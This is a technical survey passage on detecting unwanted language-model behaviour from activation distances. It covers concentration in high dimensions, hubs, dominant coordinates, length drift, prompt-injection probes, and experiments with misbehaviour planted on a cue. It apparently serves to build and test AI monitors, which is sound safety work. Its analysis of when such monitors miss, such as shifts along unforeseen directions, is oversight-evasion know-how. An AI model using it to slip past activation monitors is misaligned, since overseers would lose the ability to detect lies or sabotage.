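Suppose that an unwanted case is shifted by 0.3 standard deviations in every coordinate. Each coordinate then adds 0.09 to the squared distance on average, for a total of 0.09d. This is 0.28 of a spread in 20 dimensions, where the detector would flag such cases hardly more often than normal ones, but 4.1 spreads in 4,096 dimensions, where it would catch nearly all of them. If an unwanted case had no shift but the standard deviation of each coordinate was 5% larger than usual, its score in 4,096 dimensions would rise by 4.6 spreads on average.

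Concentration helps here because it makes ordinary scores so predictable that a small difference affecting every coordinate stands out. Adding dimensions makes detection easier when each carries part of the difference, and harder when most contribute only noise.

### The cost of not knowing the direction

Now suppose that the whole difference lies along one axis, and that the builder doesn't know which. The unwanted cases have the same distribution as ordinary ones, but with a shift of δ standard deviations along that axis. The shift raises the mean squared distance from the centre by δ², while the other coordinates add as much noise as before. For the scores to differ by one spread, the shift must satisfy

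δ² = √(2d), or δ = (2d)^(1/4)

This gives a shift of about 2.5 in 20 dimensions and about 9.5 in 4,096. A linear probe along the axis of the shift ignores all the other coordinates, so it needs a shift of only 1.

A separation of one spread is still modest. It corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76, and in 4,096 dimensions the detector would catch about 26% of unwanted cases at a false-positive rate of 5%. The next table shows the results for a shift of 3 at the same false-positive rate.

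| Dimensions | Shift needed for one spread | Rise in score from a shift of 3 | Caught at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5 | 1.42 spreads | 36% |
| 100 | 3.8 | 0.64 spreads | 16% |
| 1,000 | 6.7 | 0.20 spreads | 7.5% |
| 4,096 | 9.5 | 0.10 spreads | 6% |

A probe along the axis of the shift catches 91% of these cases in any number of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, distance from the centre does little better than flagging cases at random, which catches 5%. Using kNN distance doesn't help, because in this example it mostly follows distance from the centre, with some extra noise from the positions of the neighbours.

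A builder with a few unwanted examples can estimate the direction. The same kind of calculation gives the shift each design needs with five such examples and very many ordinary ones.

| Detector | Shift needed in 20 dimensions | Shift needed in 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Normal-only: distance from the ordinary mean | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Behaviour-only: distance from the mean of five unwanted examples | 2.7 | 10.3 |
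| Linear probe along the line joining the two means | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| Linear probe that knows the axis | 1 | 1 |

The behaviour-only detector does slightly worse than the normal-only one because five examples give a poor estimate of their centre, and its distance also includes every irrelevant coordinate. The probe along the line between the means does much better with the same five examples. Its direction is mostly noise, but it still ignores all variation at right angles to that direction. With 100 unwanted examples, the probe would need a shift of about 2.6 in 4,096 dimensions.

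All of this assumes that the next unwanted case is shifted along the same axis as the five examples. If it is shifted along a different axis, the probe will probably miss it, while the normal-only detector performs the same as before. A behaviour-only detector could also do much better than the table indicates if the unwanted examples resembled each other more than ordinary cases do in most coordinates. With only five examples, though, any such resemblance may be due to chance.

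This idealised calculation treats all 4,096 directions as equally variable, but the effective dimension (the number of directions that account for most of the variation) may be far lower. Suppose that ordinary vectors vary with a standard deviation of 1 in 20 directions and 0.01 in the rest. A detector using Euclidean distance then behaves almost as if there were 20 dimensions, and a shift of length 2.5 is enough. But the shift must be about that long in any direction, even one where 2.5 is 250 times the standard deviation.

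Mahalanobis distance rescales each direction, so a shift of length 0.1 in a quiet direction counts as 10 and becomes detectable. But the rescaling also makes the noise from all 4,096 directions count equally again, so a shift in one of the 20 busy directions must have length 9.5 rather than 2.5 to be detected. A builder can't tell which distance is better without knowing whether the unwanted behaviour appears in a busy or a quiet direction.

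### No free lunch

Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023), in *No Free Lunch*, turned the same idea into a theorem. Ordinary cases are Gaussian, with d independent attributes of variance 1, and anomalies differ only by a shift of Δ along one axis. The detector knows the ordinary distribution perfectly and flags cases with low density, which here means cases far from the centre. The flagging threshold on the squared distance is d + y√(2d), where y is chosen to give the desired false-positive rate. For large d, the true-positive rate is then approximately

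TPR ≈ FPR + φ(y) × Δ² / √(2d)

where φ(y) is the height of the standard bell curve at y. The shift moves the anomalies' scores by Δ²/√(2d) spreads, which pushes a thin slice of them over the threshold. The slice has that width and a height of φ(y), so its area is the detector's gain over random flagging. With Δ = 3, d = 4,096 and a false-positive rate of 5%, the gain is one percentage point, as in the table above. (One line of the proof gives the mean squared distance of an anomaly as 2d + Δ². This is a misprint, and the integral after it uses the correct value, d + Δ².)

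Quadrupling the number of attributes halves the gain. More ordinary data can't help, because the detector already has the ordinary distribution. Reiss and colleagues conclude that no detector can be good at finding every kind of anomaly without some assumption about which attributes matter.

The theorem assumes that Δ stays fixed as d grows. But a larger network might represent the relevant attribute more strongly as well as representing more attributes. If Δ² grew as fast as √d, sensitivity wouldn't fall. Reiss and colleagues acknowledge that real data follow more complicated distributions and leave extending the theorem to future work.

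They also experimented with a medical dataset that had eight attributes per patient. They built a kNN detector from healthy patients and used it to find patients with diabetes, adding the attributes in order of relevance. The AUROC rose until the detector had four attributes, then fell with each further one and was lowest with all eight.

The image experiments compared kNN distance with a linear probe on the same vectors. Each test treated one value of an attribute, such as one facial expression, as normal and every other value as anomalous. The table gives AUROCs for a standard network trained to recognise objects, with no further adaptation.

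| Attribute that made an image anomalous | kNN distance | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Car model | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Camera elevation (cars) | 0.795 | 0.886 |
| Identity of a face | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| Facial expression | 0.572 | 0.823 |
| Hair colour | 0.569 | 0.845 |
| Beard style | 0.576 | 0.915 |

The distances worked well for differences that the network had learned to emphasise, such as those between car models. For expressions, hair and beards, they were only slightly better than chance, although a probe could find much of the information in the same vectors. A representation can therefore contain a distinction that is barely detectable by kNN distance. This doesn't prove that the number of irrelevant attributes caused the failure, because only the medical experiment varied that number, and the probe should do better anyway since it learned from labelled anomalies.

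Fine-tuning the network on the relevant attribute improved kNN's detection of anomalies. In tests where one expression was anomalous and all the others were normal, kNN had an AUROC of 0.547 with the unadapted network. This rose to 0.708 when Reiss and colleagues fine-tuned the network to tell the normal expressions apart, but only to 0.553 when they fine-tuned it to tell people apart.

Hoshen (2023), in *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection*, illustrates the dilemma with photographs of birds. If the anomalies are birds with very long beaks, the best representation would contain only beak length. But a builder who doesn't know the anomaly in advance has to include species, pose, background and much more, and the variation in these attributes obscures the difference in beaks. Hoshen thinks builders can often avoid this problem in industry, where engineers know how their systems tend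 to fail. For video surveillance, they can assume that anomalies involve the type of object, its speed or a person's pose. He expects much less success in scientific discovery, where the interesting anomaly is often one nobody expected. A search for unforeseen misbehaviour has the same difficulty.

### When nearest neighbours provably work

Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019), in *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, give conditions under which nearest-neighbour detection succeeds. They assume that the data come from a mixture:

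P = (1 − ε)P₀ + εP₁

P₀ is the distribution of ordinary cases, P₁ that of anomalies, and ε the share of anomalies. The cases are unlabelled, so the reference set contains anomalies too. The key assumption is that a gap of at least η separates the regions the two kinds occupy. In the Gaussian theorem, ordinary and anomalous cases overlap heavily, so the two results don't conflict.

The score is called the distance to a measure. For a sample, it is

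score(x) = ((1/k) Σ ‖x − x_(j)‖^q)^(1/q)

where the sum runs over the k nearest stored points. With q = 1, it is the average distance to those points, and as q grows without limit it becomes the ordinary kNN distance. For the full distribution, a share m of the probability replaces the k neighbours. In the kNN case, the score is then the radius of the smallest ball around x that contains a share m of all cases.

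The proof is easiest to follow for this radius. A ball of radius less than η around an anomaly contains no ordinary cases, so it holds at most the share ε. If m is larger than ε, the ball needs a radius of at least η to hold the share m, so every anomaly scores at least η. A ball around an ordinary case in a dense region reaches the share m at a much smaller radius, so that case scores lower.

Ordinary cases near the edge of their region are the exception. Part of the ball around such a case falls outside the region, where there are no ordinary cases, and Gu and colleagues also assume that density is lower near the edge. The ball must therefore grow, possibly beyond η, and the detector may rank the case above a real anomaly. In language-model traffic, these cases might be legitimate requests in rare languages or unusual formats.

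In practice, the condition that m exceeds ε means that if 10 of 100,000 stored responses are unwanted, k should be above 10. Otherwise, ten nearly identical unwanted responses could be one another's neighbours and all get low scores.

The guarantee becomes much harder to use as the dimension rises. Leaving aside estimation error, an ordinary case x is safe if

(1 − ε) × a(x) × η^b ≥ m

Here b is the intrinsic dimension of the ordinary data, and a(x) describes how densely they surround x. Halving the gap divides the left side by 2^b, which is about 1,000 if b is 10 and about 10³⁰ if b is 100. In many dimensions, a slightly smaller gap can leave no ordinary cases in the safe zone.

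Estimating the distances from a sample introduces further error. For cases in the sample, the error bound of Gu and colleagues doesn't depend on the dimension, but for new cases it contains the term (4/n)(d + 1) ln 2n, where n is the sample size and d is the dimension. With 100,000 cases and 4,096 dimensions, this term is about 2. An error in a probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless at that sample size. Reducing the term to 0.01 would take about 30 million cases. This is a worst-case bound, and the actual error may be much smaller, especially if the activations have a simpler structure, such as only a few features being active at a time.

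Their experiments are broadly consistent with the theory. The average distance to the nearest neighbours had AUROCs of about 0.98 on two real datasets with 30 and 33 columns, but only 0.56 to 0.72 on four datasets with between 500 and 4,970 columns. LOF did worse on the first two datasets but better on three of the other four, reaching 0.675 against 0.570 on the one with the most columns. The datasets differ in much more than their number of columns, so dimension may not be the only reason for these results.

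Gu and colleagues also ran nearest-neighbour detectors on more than 20,000 synthetic benchmarks and compared the results with published ones for other methods. They counted a detector as failing on a benchmark if its AUROC was not clearly better than that of random scoring. The average distance to the nearest neighbours failed on 56% of the benchmarks, compared with 72% and 85% for two boundary methods, the one-class SVM and SVDD.

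### How hubs arise

In many dimensions, a few stored points can also become neighbours of an unusually large share of other points. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, call these points hubs. They drew 10,000 random points and counted how often each was among the five nearest neighbours of the others. In three dimensions, the counts were almost symmetric around five. In 100 dimensions, most points had low counts and a few had very high ones. Skewness, which is zero for a symmetric distribution, rose from 0.12 to 19.2 for Gaussian points.

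The formula for squared distance shows why. For a new case x and a stored vector r,

‖x − r‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖r‖² − 2x·r

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every stored vector, so it doesn't affect the ranking. A stored vector slightly closer to the centre than most has a smaller ‖r‖², which gives it an advantage for every new case. In three dimensions, this advantage hardly matters, because a new case usually has stored vectors right next to it. In 4,096 dimensions, no stored vector is close, so a small advantage can decide which one is nearest. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), who also measured hubs in language models, stress in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* that such a hub is still far from everything.

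With 100,000 stored Gaussian vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the most central one would be among the ten nearest neighbours of about 7% of new cases, compared with 0.01% if all stored vectors appeared equally often.

Hubs do limited harm in a normal-only kNN detector, because the score depends on the distance to a neighbour, not on which neighbour it is. They matter more for NN-d and LOF, which also use the distances from each neighbour to its own neighbours, so a single stored vector can influence thousands of scores. In a behaviour-only detector with five examples, the most central example will also tend to be the closest to ordinary traffic, so it may cause most of the false alarms.

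A detector that counts points as neighbours when they lie within a fixed radius doesn't automatically avoid hubs. In the Gaussian example, a central vector lies within a given radius of far more cases than an outlying one does. Radovanović and colleagues remark that hubs don't occur with fixed-radius neighbours, which may be true of evenly spread points but isn't true in this example.

Dividing each vector by its length, as deep kNN does, can reduce hubs. In the experiments of Radovanović and colleagues, cosine distance, which ranks neighbours the same way, produced no hubs on Gaussian data centred at the origin, because no scaled vector has a smaller ‖r‖² than the others. But if the data's mean is far from the origin, some scaled vectors will still be closer than others to the centre of the data.

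Real data also have fewer hubs than their number of columns would suggest. Radovanović and colleagues examined 50 real datasets and linked hubs to intrinsic dimension. For example, a dataset of spoken letters had 617 columns but an estimated intrinsic dimension of about 14. Its skewness was 1.1, lower than for random points in 20 dimensions.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise an objection that applies even with a perfect model of ordinary data and only one dimension. The density of a case depends on the coordinates used to describe the data, so they conclude that detecting anomalies by low density relies on strong, usually unstated assumptions.

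Suppose replies are typically 100 words long, and their lengths vary symmetrically around that value on a logarithmic scale. A 10-word reply and a 1,000-word reply then have the same density, so a detector treats them alike. If the builder measures length in words instead, the 1,000-word reply has a density 100 times lower than the 10-word reply, because the same interval on the logarithmic scale covers 100 times as many words around 1,000 as around 10. A threshold could now flag the long reply and accept the short one, although neither the replies nor their probabilities have changed.

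In general, if an invertible function f converts x into y in one dimension, the densities are related by

p_Y(y) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

In several dimensions, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives replaces f′(x). A builder can make almost any case look rare or common by choosing f. One choice makes the density equal everywhere, so no case is an anomaly. Distances have the same problem, since stretching one coordinate by a factor of ten changes which stored points are nearest.

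Once the builder of a detector has chosen a model, a layer and a way of combining tokens, the coordinates are fixed, and so are each case's density and distances. This makes the detector's output reproducible. But training selected those coordinates because they were useful for predicting text, and fixing them doesn't explain why they should be the right ones for detecting misbehaviour.

Training doesn't fully determine the distances between a network's activations. In a simple network whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, someone could multiply all the weights going into one unit by ten and divide all the weights coming out by ten. This would change the distances between activations but not the network's outputs. A distance-based detector can therefore flag different anomalies in two networks that behave identically.

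Mahalanobis distance solves part of this problem. If y = Ax + b for an invertible matrix A, the covariance matrix changes from Σ to AΣAᵀ, and the changes cancel:

(A(x − μ))ᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ (A(x − μ)) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Stretching, rotating or mixing the coordinates therefore does not change the score, but a non-linear change such as taking logarithms still does. As the shift calculation showed, treating all directions alike makes detection harder when most of them are irrelevant.

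A detector that uses the ratio of two densities, one for ordinary cases and one for unwanted cases, avoids the objection because the factor |f′(x)| appears in both and cancels. But estimating the density of unwanted cases requires examples of them or an assumption about how they are distributed. A normal-only detector in effect assumes that they are spread evenly over the chosen coordinates, so its results depend on the choice of coordinates.

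### What theory cannot settle

Theory can't determine how large a shift a lie or an act of sabotage causes in a particular model's activations, how many directions those activations ordinarily vary in, or whether different acts of sabotage shift them in the same direction. The number of directions matters because a shift of 4 standard deviations would raise the score by 2.5 times its usual standard deviation in 20 dimensions, but by less than 0.2 times in 4,096.

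The extremes of ordinary traffic matter just as much. With Gaussian data, a false-positive rate of 0.01% requires a threshold about 3.7 spreads above the mean. But if one ordinary request in 1,000 is at least 10 spreads above the mean, perhaps because it contains a pasted data file, the same false-positive rate requires a threshold above 10 spreads. In 4,096 dimensions, an unwanted case would need a shift of about 30 along a single axis to have an even chance of crossing that threshold. Whether ordinary activations have such extremes has to be measured.

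## Measurements of distance in real activation spaces

Researchers have measured distances, lengths and variances in the activations of many trained language models. These activations form hubs, as in the Gaussian example. They also share a common direction, sometimes contain one coordinate that outweighs thousands of others, and shift as the input gets longer. Any of these properties can change a kNN or radius score even when the model's behaviour is ordinary.

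### Hubs in five language models

Nielsen and colleagues measured hubs in five open models of similar size: OPT-6.7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They gave each model 50,000 fragments of 20 words from each of three text collections and kept the last layer's activation for each fragment's last token. They counted an activation as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others.

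Nielsen and colleagues include the comparison that a language model makes to predict the next token. The model compares the fragment's vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary and turns the results into probabilities. They treat one minus a token's probability as its distance from the fragment, and they proved that this distance does not concentrate as the number of dimensions grows, unless all tokens become equally probable.

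Hubs still appeared in every model, with at least one token among the ten most probable for more than 10,000 of the 50,000 fragments. The hubs were common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, and they depended on the text. For Pythia on one collection, a token's neighbour count had a rank correlation of 0.71 with its frequency in that collection, but only 0.25 with its frequency in a collection of books. When Pythia's top prediction was a hub, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 28% for other tokens. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that these hubs are sensible guesses and should not be removed.

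A detector instead measures the distance between the vectors of two texts, a distance the model never computes. Nielsen and colleagues found hubs with this measure too, but called them nuisance hubs because they tended to be neighbours of fragments with unrelated meanings. The table gives results for 50,000 fragments from one collection, before and after scaling each vector to length 1.

| Model | Hubs, raw vectors | Most appearances by one hub | Hubs, length 1 | Most appearances by one hub |
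|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 404 | 887 | 156 | 455 |
| Mistral-7B | 292 | 2,723 | 201 | 596 |
| OPT-6.7B | 181 | 700 | 180 | 707 |
| Llama-3-8B | 85 | 279 | 34 | 164 |
| OLMo-7B | 41 | 220 | 41 | 220 |

In Pythia, the hubs make up less than 1% of the fragments but fill about 15% of all neighbour places. Still, most of these hubs are mild compared with the Gaussian example, where the most central vector was a neighbour of about 7% of new cases. The equivalent share is 5.4% in Mistral and below 2% in the other four models, although their vectors also have 4,096 numbers.

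The number of coordinates isn't the only cause of hubs. Pythia had no hubs among these fragments after 512 training steps but 484 after 64,000, although its vectors had the same number of coordinates. The effect on a detector therefore has to be measured for each model. As in the Gaussian case, NN-d and LOF are more vulnerable to hubs than plain kNN distance. Nielsen and colleagues recommend correcting for hubs before comparing texts in this way, but they didn't test any anomaly detector.

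Distances between fragments concentrated only loosely. Nielsen and colleagues found a gap between zero and the smallest distance in all five models. For Pythia on the book collection, every distance was above 15 and only two were below 20. A detector with a radius of 15 around each stored fragment would therefore reject every other fragment in the collection, including ordinary ones. But a gap near zero is weaker evidence of concentration than the near-equality of all distances that Beyer and colleagues described, and the distances above the gap varied considerably.

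Nielsen and colleagues compared vocabulary tokens by Euclidean distance in OLMo, Mistral and Llama and found that the distances did not concentrate. Nuisance hubs still appeared in all three models. One token in Llama was among the ten nearest neighbours of 75,630 other tokens. Someone building a detector therefore can't rule out hubs just because distances don't concentrate.

### A shared direction

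Two random vectors with 1,024 independent coordinates are almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity typically within about 0.03 of zero. But vectors in language models tend to point in a common direction. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) reports average cosines of 0.12 for T5-large, 0.17 and 0.30 for two versions of BERT-large, and 0.32 for RoBERTa-large. These are older models, and the vectors are input embeddings, which represent tokens before the first layer, so this is only indirect evidence about activations in current models.

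If many vectors are scaled to length 1, the squared length of their mean is approximately the average cosine between pairs. An average cosine of 0.32 therefore means that the mean vector has length of about 0.57, whereas for random directions its length would be close to zero.

If two activations m + u and m + v share a component m, it cancels in the Euclidean distance between them but still affects their cosine similarity. After scaling to unit length, an activation whose individual part u is small lies close to the shared direction, and so moderately close to all the others, which makes it a likely hub. An unwanted case with such an activation would look ordinary to a normal-only detector based on cosine distance. Subtracting the reference mean before scaling (centring) removes the shared component.

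### A few very large coordinates

In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel described "rogue dimensions", single coordinates that dominate measures of similarity in transformer models. In 2024, a paper led by Mingjie Sun named the most extreme values "massive activations" and defined them as values above 100 that are also at least 1,000 times the median. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same definition.

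According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), every trained transformer examined so far has a few coordinates hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. They occur at a single token position and barely change between inputs. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) locates them at the start token and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. They appear in the early layers, persist through the middle ones and fade towards the end.

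The final layer has a different kind of outlier, coordinates that are extreme for most inputs rather than only at particular tokens. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) traces them to a tendency to predict frequent words. Outliers may therefore still distort distances measured at the final layer.

The largest activations vary greatly in size between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model. Part of this difference may come from which tokens were measured. Training also affects activation sizes. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues trained without the usual outliers by changing the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights.

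In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) measured how far one such coordinate can distort a comparison. They collected pairs of sentences that differed only in negation, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". For each of four languages, they averaged the difference in activations over 150 pairs. They measured the cosine similarity between the four resulting directions with and without the largest coordinate.

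| Model | Share of squared length in the largest coordinate | Average cosine between languages | The same without that coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.2–52.7% | 0.540 | 0.642 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 85.5–92.6% | 0.960 | 0.643 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.9–93.2% | 0.965 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.1–3.8% | 0.679 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0–1.3% | 0.667 | 0.668 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1–1.9% | 0.658 | 0.657 |

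The inflated cosines in the two larger Gemma models follow from simple arithmetic. If one coordinate holds a share ρ of the squared length of both vectors, with the same sign, and the remaining coordinates have a cosine of c, then

cosine = ρ + (1 − ρ) × c

With ρ = 0.89 and c = 0.643, this gives a cosine of 0.961, almost exactly the measured value for Gemma-3-4B. As ρ approaches 1, the cosine also approaches 1, whatever the other coordinates contain. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) proves a similar result to explain why outlier tokens from different images look nearly identical.

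The large coordinate had almost no effect on negation. Nguyen and colleagues could make a model insert or drop a "not" in its translation by adding or subtracting the negation direction. When they set the large coordinate to zero and rescaled the direction to its original length, the success rate changed by less than one percentage point on average. A cosine-based detector would have given most of its weight to a coordinate that barely affected the behaviour.

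A large coordinate cancels in Euclidean distance if it is constant across activations, as a shared direction does. Here the coordinate evidently did not cancel, since these directions are differences between activations. The directions are averages, though, so the coordinate's share of the distance between two individual activations could be larger or smaller.

### Effective dimension by layer

*Model Internal Sleuthing* also counted how many directions account for most of the variance at each layer. In models with very large middle-layer activations, one or two directions were enough to explain 50% to 90% of the variance at those depths. In models without them, it took hundreds of directions at every depth.

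Distances don't concentrate when the effective dimension is only one or two, but this helps a distance-based detector only if the behaviour changes the dominant direction. Suppose one direction holds 90% of the variance and the remaining 10% is spread evenly over 4,095 others. By the same calculation as in the Gaussian example, an unwanted case shifted along one of the small directions must move by about 230 of that direction's standard deviations to raise its squared distance from the centre by one spread. If the builder deletes the dominant direction, about 9.5 standard deviations are enough.

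The other models are closer to the Gaussian example with a few hundred dimensions. If 300 directions varied equally and the rest did not vary, the required shift would be about 5 standard deviations.

These counts assume flat directions, but activations could also lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the flat space needed to contain it. Nearest-neighbour distances at short range depend on the surface's dimension. Cheng and colleagues, whose text fragments Nielsen and colleagues reused, estimated this dimension in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2025). They found that it rises and falls with depth, so a threshold or value of k chosen at one layer may not suit another.

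### Rescaling the activations

Suppose a reference set has one large coordinate, with mean 1,000 and standard deviation 100, and one small coordinate, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The new case is (1000, 2), and two stored vectors are A = (1100, 2) and B = (990, −1). A matches the new case in the small coordinate and differs by one standard deviation in the large one. B differs by three standard deviations in the small coordinate.

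| Treatment | Distance to A | Distance to B | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10.4 | B |
| Centring only | 100 | 10.4 | B |
| Centring and dividing by the standard deviation | 1 | 3.0 | A |

Standardising, which divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, makes A the nearest instead. Scaling the raw vectors to length 1 would also make A the nearest, but only by a small margin, with cosine similarities of 0.99999998 for A and 0.999995 for B. Both round to 1 in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models.

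Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, describes a detector that combines these steps. It subtracts the reference mean, divides by the standard deviation and only then scales to length 1:

z = (h − μ) / σ, then z / ‖z‖

The order matters because, if the builder scales first, the large coordinate mostly determines the vector's length, so a 10% fluctuation in it changes all the other coordinates by roughly 10%.

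Standardising works less well when the large value appears only occasionally, for example because some prompts end in a full stop and others don't. If a coordinate is 0 in 99% of cases and 1,000 in the rest, its standard deviation is about 100, so the rare cases are still about 10 standard deviations from the mean. In 4,096 dimensions, this coordinate alone raises the squared distance from the centre by about 1.1 times its usual spread, so a normal-only detector would flag these harmless cases more often than others. Capping extreme values would prevent this, but it could also remove the evidence if the unwanted behaviour produces extreme values.

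Euclidean distance on standardised data also counts correlated coordinates as separate evidence. Whitening corrects for this by rotating and rescaling the data so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Euclidean distance after whitening is the Mahalanobis distance. For two standardised coordinates with a correlation of 0.9, the differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have length 1.41 before whitening. Afterwards, (1, 1) has length 1.03, while (1, −1), which goes against the correlation, has length 4.47.

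Small reference sets are a problem here, as they are for any Mahalanobis distance. Ronchetti's detector, for example, stores 100 examples of 2,560 numbers each at every layer it uses. After centring, these vectors span at most 99 directions, so the estimated variance in the other 2,461 is zero. Shrinkage replaces the estimated matrix S with a mixture

S_λ = (1 − λ)S + λτI

where τ is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and λ lies between 0 and 1. Every direction now has some variance, but λ determines much of the score. With λ = 0.1 and standardised coordinates, a move in one of the unseen directions counts about 15 times as much as an equal move in a typical direction that the 100 examples span. Ordinary new cases will also differ from the reference set in the unseen directions, so the threshold has to come from held-out cases.

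A builder can choose the λ that best predicts held-out ordinary activations, though that value isn't necessarily the best for detection. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) proposes normalising the vectors before computing Mahalanobis distance. One reason to try this is that a Gaussian fits poorly if some vectors are much longer than others. Normalising has the same drawback here as in deep kNN.

### Drift with input length

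Ronchetti measured how the last token's activation changes with input length in two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it. Each input contained a passage, a question and an answer, and the detector was meant to classify whether the passage supported the answer. Ronchetti standardised the activations using statistics from a reference set of short inputs. He then compared the mean activation for supported answers in the reference set with the mean for new supported answers in each length range. The table gives cosine similarities, averaged over layers.

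| Length of new inputs | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma-4-E4B-it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 256 tokens | 0.840 | 0.910 |
| 257 to 1,000 tokens | 0.179 | 0.063 |
| Over 1,000 tokens | 0.255 | 0.248 |

The average distance to the 13 nearest stored examples also rose, from 0.706 to 0.869 in Qwen3.5-4B and from 0.676 to 0.842 in Gemma-4-E4B-it. A detector built only from short, normal inputs would tend to flag long inputs regardless of their content.

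Length may not be the only cause, because similarity was lower for medium inputs than for long ones in both models. The short reference examples all came from one question-answering dataset, while the new inputs came from a collection of six, including medical and financial ones. The longer inputs probably also differed in topic and style. Adding neutral text to the same inputs would be a cleaner test of the effect of length.

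Ronchetti credits the discovery of the drift to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026), whose experiments measured something related but different. The paper studied linear probes meant to detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email or web page for an agent to read. In the usual test data, injections arrive at predictable points in a conversation and make the text longer. A simple classifier that used seven numbers about position and length, and no activations, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

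Kale and Vishwanath then tested ordinary probes on "clean twins", the same moments in the same tasks without the injection. Across six models, the probes flagged a median of 80% of the twins in applications seen in training. So the last token's activation contains information about the stage of the conversation, which can lead a classifier to flag a clean input as an attack. A distance-based detector has no labels indicating which differences matter, so it is likely to be at least as vulnerable.

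The obvious remedy is to compare inputs only with others of similar length. Ronchetti keeps one reference set for inputs of up to 256 tokens and another for longer ones, each with its own mean and standard deviations. A normal-only detector would also need a separate threshold and separate calibration data for each length range. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, each range would need at least 9,999 ordinary cases, and there may not be enough very long conversations.

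### Choosing tokens and layers

If a detector scores individual tokens, the nearest neighbours of each token's activation may mostly reflect vocabulary. *An Intrinsic Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (Ghader and Monz, 2019) examines the ten nearest neighbours of word activations in transformer translation models. Between 67% and 74% of the neighbours were synonyms, opposites or other directly related words in a standard lexical database. These models are old and small, but the result suggests that a token-level detector could flag a word just because it is rare.

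Averaging over tokens dilutes this effect, but it can make the contribution of a massive activation depend on message length. Suppose the start token has a value of 8,000 in one coordinate, as in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and all other tokens have values near zero. The average is 400 for a 20-token message and 4 for a 2,000-token message, so this coordinate alone puts the two 396 apart. Taking the largest value in each coordinate instead gives 8,000 for both messages, which hides any smaller variation in that coordinate. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, the activation of such a token keeps almost the same direction across inputs and later layers. Leaving that token out of the average should therefore lose little information about the input.

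The last token's activation avoids this problem in long inputs and can draw on everything before it, but it has to represent thousands of tokens in one vector. Ronchetti also tried reading the activation at every 256th token and averaging the two highest risk scores. This can pick up a harmful passage in the middle of a long document. It doesn't help when the evidence comes from comparing the beginning with the end, because an activation can't reflect later text. In the question-answering inputs, the answer came last, so the earlier readings couldn't be used to check it.

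The best layer is harder to choose in advance. Kale and Vishwanath's probes scored close to 1.0 at most layers on held-out training data, so they chose the layer nearest the middle among those that were almost tied. In new applications, the middle layer was best for three of the six models. For two others, its AUROC was 0.04 below the best, and for Qwen3.5-9B, where early layers worked better, it was 0.08 below. The very earliest layers transferred worst. The middle is a reasonable default for a probe, but massive activations persist there, so a distance-based detector depends more on rescaling at those layers.

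Ronchetti's detector avoids a single choice by combining nine layers. It weights each by how well it separates the two classes in the reference set:

J = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / W

Here μ₀ and μ₁ are the class means, and W is the sum over both classes of the average squared distance between an example and its class mean. The weight is proportional to e^J, so a layer with J = 0.5 gets only about 1.6 times the weight of a layer with no separation. Computing J also requires examples of both classes, which the builder of a normal-only detector doesn't have.

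That builder can still use ordinary data to count hubs, look for dominant coordinates and measure drift at each layer. These checks can rule out a layer where one irrelevant coordinate determines every distance, but they can't show whether a lie or an act of sabotage would stand out at the remaining layers. In Gemma-3-4B, the part of the activation difference that controlled negation made up only about a tenth of the difference's squared length, and Nguyen and colleagues needed labelled sentence pairs and interventions on the model to identify it. A similar test for misbehaviour requires a model that is known to misbehave.

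## Experiments with behaviours planted in language models

To create a model that misbehaves on cue, researchers can fine-tune an open model (train it further on a small dataset) to behave one way by default and another way when a cue appears in the prompt. They then build a detector from the default behaviour. Because they planted the other behaviour, they know which cases the detector should flag, which nobody knows for real traffic.

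### Flagging an unusual reason

Many of these experiments follow a proposal in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), by Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model knows when nobody can rely on its outputs.

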